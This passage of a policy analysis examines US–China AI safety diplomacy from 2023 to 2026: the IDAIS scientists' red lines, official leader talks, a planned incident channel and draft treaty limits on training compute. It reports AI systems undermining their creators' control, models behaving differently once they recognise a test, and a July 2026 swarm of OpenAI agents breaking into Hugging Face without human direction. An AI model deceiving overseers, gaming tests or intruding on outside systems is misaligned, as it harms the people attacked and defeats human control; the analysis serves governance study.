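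The group turned to procedure in Venice that September, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. First, for emergency preparedness, national safety authorities would register models, report incidents to one another and agree in advance on tripwires and contingency plans. Second, for safety assurance, regulators would set early-warning thresholds short of the red lines. A developer whose model crossed one would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The third proposal is research on verification, so that states could eventually check one another's claims.

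The July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai focused on deception. The scientists concluded that some existing AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design. During the dialogue, Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, met a group of conference guests that included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and best-known signatory (TMTPost, 2025).

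At the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, the signatories shifted their focus to cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints their statement in English and Chinese. The signatories say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also want governments and developers to set cyber-capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and to put these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

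| Meeting | Main concern | What would trigger action | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | Uncontrolled frontier AI | Red lines, not listed | Regulators and independent auditors |
| Beijing, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five red lines | National regulators, subject to an international audit |
| Venice, 2024 | Lack of preparation for both | Early-warning thresholds short of the red lines | National authorities, auditors and independent experts |
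| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception by AI systems | "Verifiable" red lines | An international body would coordinate verification |
| London, 2026 | Attacks by non-state actors | Thresholds of cyber capability | Each leading country's own evaluators |

The procedures became more specific over these two and a half years, but the thresholds did not. None of the statements gives an amount of training compute or a test score, and nobody has defined "unduly" or "substantially". The scientists gave a hard number only for budgets. At Ditchley and in Beijing, they wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research money on safety. By Venice, they were asking for research funds worth "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research.

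The first red line forbids self-improvement only "without explicit human approval and assistance", so a company could still build superintelligence if its staff approved and helped with every step. None of the five statements calls for a ban on superintelligence, although several IDAIS scientists separately backed a prohibition in the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025.

The cyber line has already had something like a test. In London the scientists wrote that some frontier systems could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, which is very close to, and arguably past, what they had said in Beijing no system should be able to do. Nobody had set up a procedure for shutting such systems down, and instead of requesting one, the London signatories asked for testing, delayed releases and identity checks on users. Perhaps they had become more realistic about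 what governments would accept, since both governments fear terrorists with AI and neither has to give anything up to say so. But the London agenda is further from a limit on superintelligence than the Beijing one, and it mentions loss of control only as one of the "broader" risks ahead.

### Whom the participants can speak for

Officially, all the participants speak for themselves, but the Chinese ones have much closer ties to their government than the Western ones have to the US government.

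Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, chaired the expert committee that wrote China's AI governance principles in 2019 and its AI ethics code in 2021. Fu Ying, who signed the same three statements, spent most of her career as a diplomat. Xi publicly praised Yao in a letter in June 2024. Zhang is a former president of Baidu and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

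These connections give them access but also limit what they can say. Chinese universities answer to the Communist Party, and a professor who publicly attacked the leadership's AI policy would probably not stay in the dialogue for long. In the Brookings–Tsinghua series, Xiao Qian of CISS opens the Tsinghua collection by asking Washington to change its "mindset" and does not criticise Beijing, while Hass calls his own country's diplomacy unprepared. Kyle Chan, another Brookings fellow, told China Daily in October 2026 that an official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top". Without it, they are presumably more careful.

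The Americans are freer, but they have their own interests and less access to government. Hass and his colleague R. David Edelman are former officials of a Democratic administration. Sam Bowman, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, works at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advises xAI and Scale AI. Several of the most prominent Western members of IDAIS, including Bengio and Hinton, are not based in the United States. IDAIS has met in Britain, China and Italy but never in the United States. Its organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, but no equivalent in Washington. If ideas from the talks reach governments, they probably reach Beijing more easily than Washington.

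Neither group includes the people who would have to decide. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing AI models often have no power over policy, and the people who do have that power can't evaluate a model.

### What rivals can work on without giving secrets away

Talks could do harm by leaking information. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two kinds of leak. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can already do. The second kind could speed up a race even if nobody learned any technique, because a government that discovers it is behind may try harder to catch up.

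The *Singapore Consensus* is a list of research priorities from a 2025 conference in Singapore. It rests on the idea that some safety research gives nobody a competitive advantage. The usual comparison is with aircraft manufacturers, which compete for customers but share information about crashes. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and CAICT. Neither edition commits anyone to do the research or to collaborate on it.

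Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) sort areas of work more carefully in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. For each of four areas, they ask whether cooperation would make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

Protocols appear to be one of the safer areas for cooperation, because two countries that agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a company's safety plan should contain, are mostly writing down what both already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have often used standards bodies to favour their own industries.

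The other area is research on verification. A verification tool checks a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing went into a training run, so it need not reveal anything new about the model. But inspectors inside a data centre would see its security arrangements, and building checks into chips may require detailed knowledge of how the chips work. A country that helps to design a tool could also build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

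Whether rivals can safely cooperate on evaluation depends heavily on what the test is for. Sharing a test for false or biased answers reveals little. But to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can also make models more capable. An instruction as simple as "think step by step" once greatly improved models' results. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a target to train towards. For these reasons, Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluation as more difficult for rivals to cooperate on than verification. They say the same of shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, which a partner could misuse or sabotage.

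They do not assess safety training separately, but it is probably one of the riskier areas. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. This method made models less likely to give harmful answers but also far more useful, so a country that shared its best safety training could help its rival build a better product.

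This ranking rests on reasoned judgement, because nobody has counted how much leaked from past joint projects. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. Several, including Bengio and two Safe AI Forum staff members, help to run the dialogues or take part in them, so they had some reason to hope that cooperation could be safe. Still, the argument about verification is convincing, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants a binding limit, because such a limit would need verification research more than any other kind.

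At the Brookings event where Chan spoke, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested more ambitious exchanges, on how to evaluate the risk of losing control and how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. These are evaluation topics, so they carry some of the same risk, because a developer who knew how a rival disguised its tests could train a model to pass them. But unlike a common definition of "incident", they bear directly on superintelligence.

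### Whether the meetings change policy

Chinese official language now sounds much like the scientists'. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes the speech. MIRI is an American institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, so it has reason to look for good signs. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has almost the same list and adds that AI must always remain "under human control".

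This language need not have come from Venice, despite the early-warning thresholds and emergency preparedness discussed there. The wording about human control was already in the ethics code that Xue's committee issued in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. Early warning and emergency response are stock terms of Chinese disaster planning, and China's 2007 law on emergencies has chapters on both. Chinese participants may even have brought their government's vocabulary to Venice. The ethics code shows that Chinese experts can get their phrases into official policy, but not that they needed foreign scientists to do it.

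New institutions are somewhat better evidence than agreed phrases. In February 2025, five months after the Venice signatories had urged states to support AI safety institutes, a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to such institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied its origins for the Carnegie Endowment and argue that concern about AI safety can spread between very different political systems. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that it is less clear whether the association amounts to a serious national commitment.

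Chinese leaders also hear about these risks from people outside the dialogues. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to the *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China. He had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements.

The incident channel of September 2026 is limited evidence that CISS influenced the two governments. Xiao had called for better communication about major AI incidents before Trump visited Beijing in May. On 24 September, the day Xi landed in the United States, Sun suggested that the two countries settle which incidents require notification (China Daily, *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026). But diplomats usually settle such texts before the leaders meet, so Sun may have been preparing readers for something already agreed. The year's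 incidents could also have prompted the governments to act. Stronger evidence would be an idea that neither government held, that first appeared in a dialogue, and that an official later admitted taking from it. No such case is public so far.

### The objection that agreement costs nothing

Governments can let scientists sign almost anything because track two gives them "total deniability", as Edelman, who defends it, says. The organisers of IDAIS also choose whom to invite, and people who already worry about extreme risks will naturally agree that the risks are extreme. Some insiders are impatient too. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, describes scientists and policymakers who "nodded gravely" at Hinton's warnings in Shanghai, and sees a paradox in conference after conference identifying the same shared risks.

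Edelman replies that the dialogues are useful because they ask little of governments. Officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues", but they can take up an idea from one or walk away from it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who joined a separate round of talks in Thailand in 2024, told DefenseScoop (2024) that he could be cynical as well but that "we ought to try". There is also a precedent in the seismologists who spent nearly two decades designing a monitoring system before there was a treaty to monitor. Signing a statement may also be riskier for a Chinese scientist than for a Canadian one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-hosted a meeting whose participants said that AI systems were already undermining human control. It is unlikely to have done so against the government's wishes.

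This is a good reason to hold the talks, but their statements are not evidence that either government would accept a limit. Beijing has tolerated red lines without numerical thresholds, and Washington has mostly ignored them. A joint experiment would be more informative, because a government would have to permit something it could refuse. American seismologists needed that kind of permission to put instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in 1986. In an AI equivalent, American researchers might try to confirm how much computing a small training run in a Chinese data centre used, while Chinese researchers did the same in the United States. None of these dialogues has yet produced such an experiment.

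## Getting government authority: official talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese researchers can measure training runs in each other's data centres only with the host government's permission, which only official talks can produce. Between May 2024 and early December 2026, the two governments held one meeting wholly about AI, discussed it once during trade negotiations, and raised it in at least four meetings between their leaders. These talks produced a promise about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and an agreement to set up an incident channel. Neither government has announced giving scientists a technical question to answer.

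### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and the first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. China's science ministry, economic planners, internet regulator and industry ministry took part in support, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

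Beijing had put its experts on the United States in charge of the talks, rather than the officials who usually negotiate about AI. In Geopolitechs' reading, China wanted the dialogue to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks once had, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety and misuse. This helps explain the mismatch between the two delegations. The Chinese objected to export controls, while the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. Each side published its own summary, and the talks produced no joint statement, project or rule. The two governments later agreed in principle to a second round but never held it.

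The leaders got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, at Biden's last meeting with Xi as president. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese summary included the same point. "Affirmed the need" is weaker than a promise to act, but both governments published the statement and it is clear what it covers, so it counts as a political commitment, the fourth of the six rungs on the ladder of outcomes. Neither side can check that the other is complying, because outsiders can't see what the software in a nuclear command system does. The statement also doesn't limit the building of any kind of AI.

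### Beijing, May 2026

Tsinghua CISS found it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

The White House made no formal announcement at the time, so this account of the American position relies on two television interviews that Geopolitechs transcribes. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails "when we are competing with each other", and a few sentences later that "we want to have some guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors"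 such as criminals and terrorists. Such a protocol would restrict third parties without limiting what either government could build.

Fudan University (2026) concluded that the visit had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. That assessment was generous, because the agreement was only to hold talks, with no date, agenda or lead official. It belongs on the bottom rung, as an exchange of views, and the talks had not yet taken place.

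### New York and Washington, September 2026

In early September, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported that the coming talks would be the first of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. Instead, they were part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a long paragraph on trade and one short sentence on AI. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

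Bessent and He have the advantage of direct access to their leaders. Both governments also want the trade talks to continue, which may protect the AI talks from the next quarrel. But neither man's staff tests AI models or handles cyberattacks. And once AI is part of a trade negotiation, either side can offer or withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions such as looser chip controls.

After the meeting, Bessent told reporters the dialogue now existed and the two sides might meet again in two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how the system would work.

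Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China wanted the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a gap between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy, since Bessent had just offered China a formal channel. The gap is narrower than it looks, because an alert system does not restrict AI development.

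Each government then published its own account of the results. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* has the Chinese one. The passages on AI match almost sentence for sentence:

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides agreed "on the establishment of" an "AI Dialogue" |
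| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Apart from "SI" and "AI", the two texts differ mainly in their verbs. The American "established" suggests that the dialogue already exists, whereas the Chinese "agreed on the establishment" suggests that work remains to create it. The Chinese wording turned out to be more accurate, because on 10 November Bessent was still describing the dialogue as something the two countries were setting up (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). The American text would have allowed a meeting in October, but neither text allows for one in December.

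Neither passage names a lead official or mentions scientists. The dialogue's only stated task is to exchange views, so it stays on the bottom rung. The channel, which the two governments have agreed to build, is on the third rung.

At the summit, the two countries also separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's statement, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an autonomous weapon misfired near Taiwan, officers would probably use the military line. Nobody has said publicly how that line would connect to the one for AI incidents.

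### The November round

On 10 November Bessent spoke about the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A Chinese-language report from the Russian agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), reports him saying that Washington and Beijing were still building the incident channel.

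The line about testing was the most promising in the speech, because officials can hardly compare test methods without the people who run the tests. Such a comparison could give scientists their first official task. But the line expressed one minister's expectation, in remarks his own staff had prepared, and he did not say that Beijing shared it. Testing is also among the harder subjects for rivals to discuss safely. The speech has no place on the ladder because a speech by one side is not a result.

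It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Yonhap had already interpreted the "next exchange" in the September text as that meeting. On 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries would affect the summit. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, criticised exclusive blocs and said the two sides were in touch about the leaders' meeting (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). Mao did not mention a round of the dialogue.

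Neither government appears to have announced a separate session on AI, a list of participants or any results. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced on the day of the summit that the new Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The AI officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the summit as the November exchange. The summit lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, so there can't have been much time to discuss how to test a frontier model.

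Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' gathering in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's recommendation. It does not say that Trump accepted it, and it does not mention weapons.

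Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an agreement about military AI. Lawder and Chiacu quote three versions of it from the same interview. The first is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", the second that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and the third that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would restrict a drone that picks its own target, while the third would allow one as long as a person had ordered the operation. Few governments plan to launch a major operation with no human involved, so neither side would give anything up by agreeing to the third version.

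Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of the three. Perhaps Xi agreed in private and the Chinese summary left it out. Bessent may also have turned a general remark about human control into something more definite, which would fit the Chinese text better. In Lima, both governments had published the same point, so readers did not have to choose between accounts. A Chinese official repeating the military wording would help settle the matter, though somebody would still have to decide which version the leaders had agreed on.

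The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Lawder and Chiacu expect them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce, which Ng says runs until 10 January 2027. Neither government has published an AI agenda for the meeting.

| Result | What both sides confirm | What only one side says | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They talked | Each complained about the other | Exchange of views |
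| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important | Political commitment |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They would talk about AI | US: a protocol against non-state actors | Exchange of views, promised |
| New York, September 2026 | They talked about AI | US: a proposal for incident notices | Exchange of views |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, and a channel to be built | US: both will say "SI" | Exchange of views; incident channel, agreed |
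| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | Not applicable | US: an exchange of testing methods | None |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | They discussed AI | US: human involvement in military decisions | Exchange of views; political commitment if Beijing confirms |

The strongest result is therefore the 2024 Lima statement. The 2026 agreements concern channels for talks, which could become useful if the governments used them for a specific task.

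### Testing the incident channel on a real break-in

The idea of an incident channel is older than the Trump–Xi talks. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed such a channel weeks after the Geneva meeting, drawing on the Cold War. The best-known model is the line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Its operators exchanged test messages every hour to check that the line worked.

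One way to test the new channel is to ask what difference it would have made if it had been open in July 2026. That month a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, working without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. It was one of several times that year that American developers' models broke into outside companies' systems, mostly while the developers were testing the models.

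OpenAI or Hugging Face would have known about the attack before either government did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council how his staff had tried to fight back. According to Roytburg, they first tried closed American models, whose safeguards blocked the work, and then used an open Chinese model. An American company was therefore able to use a Chinese model to defend itself against American AI agents without going through a diplomatic channel.

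The incident channel runs between governments, so a company would first have to tell Washington. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, points out that the plan gives the private sector no role. A company has reasons to wait, since the news could embarrass it, move its share price or invite a lawsuit. Existing reporting rules do not solve this problem. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. It counted loss of control as an incident only if somebody died or was injured, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not have qualified. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident to the authorities.

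It is also uncertain whether the attack would have been serious enough. American officials have described the threshold in three ways: an incident that could threaten national security (in New York), any "SI incident" (in the September text), and a "serious" incident (in Bessent's November speech). Taken literally, the September wording would cover every chatbot failure, which would quickly make the line useless. Under the New York wording, Washington could have called the Hugging Face attack a private matter between two American companies. Beijing might have disagreed, because Chinese developers publish models on the site, and an intruder who altered those files could have harmed users in both countries.

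A more workable threshold would depend on the agents' behaviour. A government might have to send a notice when an AI system has entered a foreign network without permission, or when its developer cannot confirm that every copy has stopped. It would not have to report a chatbot for giving bad advice. The Hugging Face attack would have met this threshold if any of the agents had reached a Chinese server, or if OpenAI had been unsure whether they had all stopped.

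Neither government has said who would answer messages on the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it, but a finance minister is the wrong person to receive an urgent list of compromised servers. The duty could go to a cyber agency, the foreign ministries or the leaders' own staff. Past failures of communication between the two countries had more to do with willingness than with equipment. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. A 2015 cyber agreement included a hotline, but the dialogue it belonged to stopped meeting after 2017.

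A notice would need to arrive within hours, before the other government mistook the intrusion for an attack. The worst case would resemble July's incident. If the 700 agents had entered a Chinese bank instead, Chinese defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers, which might look like a state attack. Washington could quickly tell Beijing when the intrusion began, which addresses it came from, and whether the developer had stopped it, without revealing how the model worked.

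Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had attacked a bank could falsely blame a runaway model, so the message would need evidence that the recipient could check against its own records. If Beijing believed the message, it could warn other banks, search for surviving copies of the model and hold back from retaliating. It could also use the message to learn which American developer had weak security. The September text does not oblige the recipient to do anything.

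A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how to fill some of these gaps, because it set a threshold, a deadline and a duty to act. Each country agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. A similar agreement for AI would have to cover weapons that can copy themselves, and open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, it is hard to say which country would be responsible for the incident.

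Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants the two governments to agree on points of contact, incident categories and emergency procedures. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed dangerous encounters at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime talks have lasted, but China suspended them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. An AI channel would have to stay open during such disputes, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

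### Whether modest talks are worth having

Supporters of the talks disagree about whether trust must come first. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, called the New York meeting a success because both sides had agreed to keep talking, and said that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun told the same reporters, Lim and Kok, that an alert system doesn't need such trust, only that both countries admit they are vulnerable. Sun's argument is stronger for incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline because they distrusted each other. Chen's point applies more to a limit on development, where a country that complied while its rival cheated could lose a great deal.

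Most of the case for starting small comes from people who have worked on such talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that scientists' dialogues are useful but that there is "no substitute" for contact between governments, even if it is "quite modest at first". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks 2026 is a much better time for such contact than 2024 was. His colleague Matt Sheehan proposes that the two sides compare ways of testing for loss of control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Officials who have met several times are more likely to answer each other's calls and believe what they are told.

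*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who support talks because the meetings would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn about the United States in the same way, which is one objection to holding talks at all. This objection is serious if a delegation includes people who know how a frontier model works, but much less so if two finance officials are reading from prepared notes. Talks that include such experts are the most likely to help with superintelligence, but also the most likely to reveal sensitive information. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on what each side will disclose.

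Critics in each country also suspect the other of using talks to gain time. American sceptics fear that Beijing will use the prospect of cooperation to win looser chip controls while its developers catch up. Asia Times (2026) found similar suspicion in China, where state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. In ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, a former American diplomat admits that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances", but still wants the two sides to talk.

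If China hoped the talks would reduce American pressure, it has seen little relief. Twelve days before the New York talks, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. These actions are evidence against the claim that talks make the US more lenient toward China. Both meetings still went ahead, which suggests that the AI dialogue can survive a fair amount of hostility. But the dialogue has not yet required major concessions from either government, which has made it easier to sustain.

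For superintelligence, the most important objection is that modest steps may replace real limits. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September talks, called for the two governments to discuss the speed of frontier development. The week of the talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a sequence of steps to the Security Council. As Roytburg reports it, countries would first agree on something easy, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have begun with the alert system. It is the least demanding of the three steps and can work without the other two, so setting it up creates no pressure to go further.

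The Asia Society gives an institutional reason to expect the talks to stall there. It argues that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies in both countries can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise what follows. A process would need named officials, a timetable and a question for experts, as the Geneva seismologists had in 1958. None of these was public by early December.

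Still, the channel displaced no treaty that anyone has identified, because neither government was offering to limit frontier development in September 2026. The risk that it will displace stronger measures will grow after a serious incident, when the public may demand more and officials will be able to point to the channel. The partial test ban of 1963 is a warning, since it reduced fallout but let the arms race continue with underground tests. If both governments respond to the next big break-in by praising their hotline and changing nothing else, the critics will have been right that a small step can displace a larger one.

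## Choosing what the agreement would limit

If the two governments appointed scientists to answer a technical question, the most useful one might be what an agreement should limit. The six main candidates are superintelligence itself, training compute, dangerous capabilities, automated AI research, the use or release of AI, and further development after a worrying test result. Negotiators would need something that both sides define in the same way, that each can check in the other's territory, and that still matches the danger several years later, but none of the six meets all three requirements.

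| What to limit | Can the parties define it? | Can they check it? | Would it stay current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | Only loosely | Not before somebody builds it | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes, once they agree what to count | Probably, at known data centres | Only for a few years |
| Dangerous capabilities | Only through agreed tests | Only with access to the rival's models | Only with new tests |
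| Automated AI research | No agreed measure exists | Only from inside the companies | Unclear |
| Use or release | Fairly well | Easily for published weights, hardly at all for military software | Mostly |
| Development after a test result | As well as they can define the test | Only with testers both sides trust | Only with new tests |

### A ban on superintelligence itself

The best-known call for a ban is the Superintelligence Statement. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control.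 *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) prints it in full.

The American signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* also mentions several researchers based in China, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two founders of IDAIS. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the campaign. The idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but none of the signatories can commit either government.

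The signatories also disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Another, Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but a treaty banning its development would also have to say which of today's projects count as development. The two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, would be difficult to apply as well. Somebody would have to decide which scientists make up a consensus, and each government would presumably want a veto. In the United States, polls can measure public support. The institute published one with the statement, in which 64% of respondents wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. It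 is hard to see what would count as an independent measure of public support in China.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, but the draft does not require such a test. It presumes that anyone who breaks its limits on AI development without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to show that somebody broke a limit.

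The main limits are amounts of training compute:

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer reports the run beforehand, uses only approved techniques and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from special exceptions such as medical technology |
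| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. The largest training runs now use more than a hundred times as much compute as the 10²⁴ ceiling allows, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Owners could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

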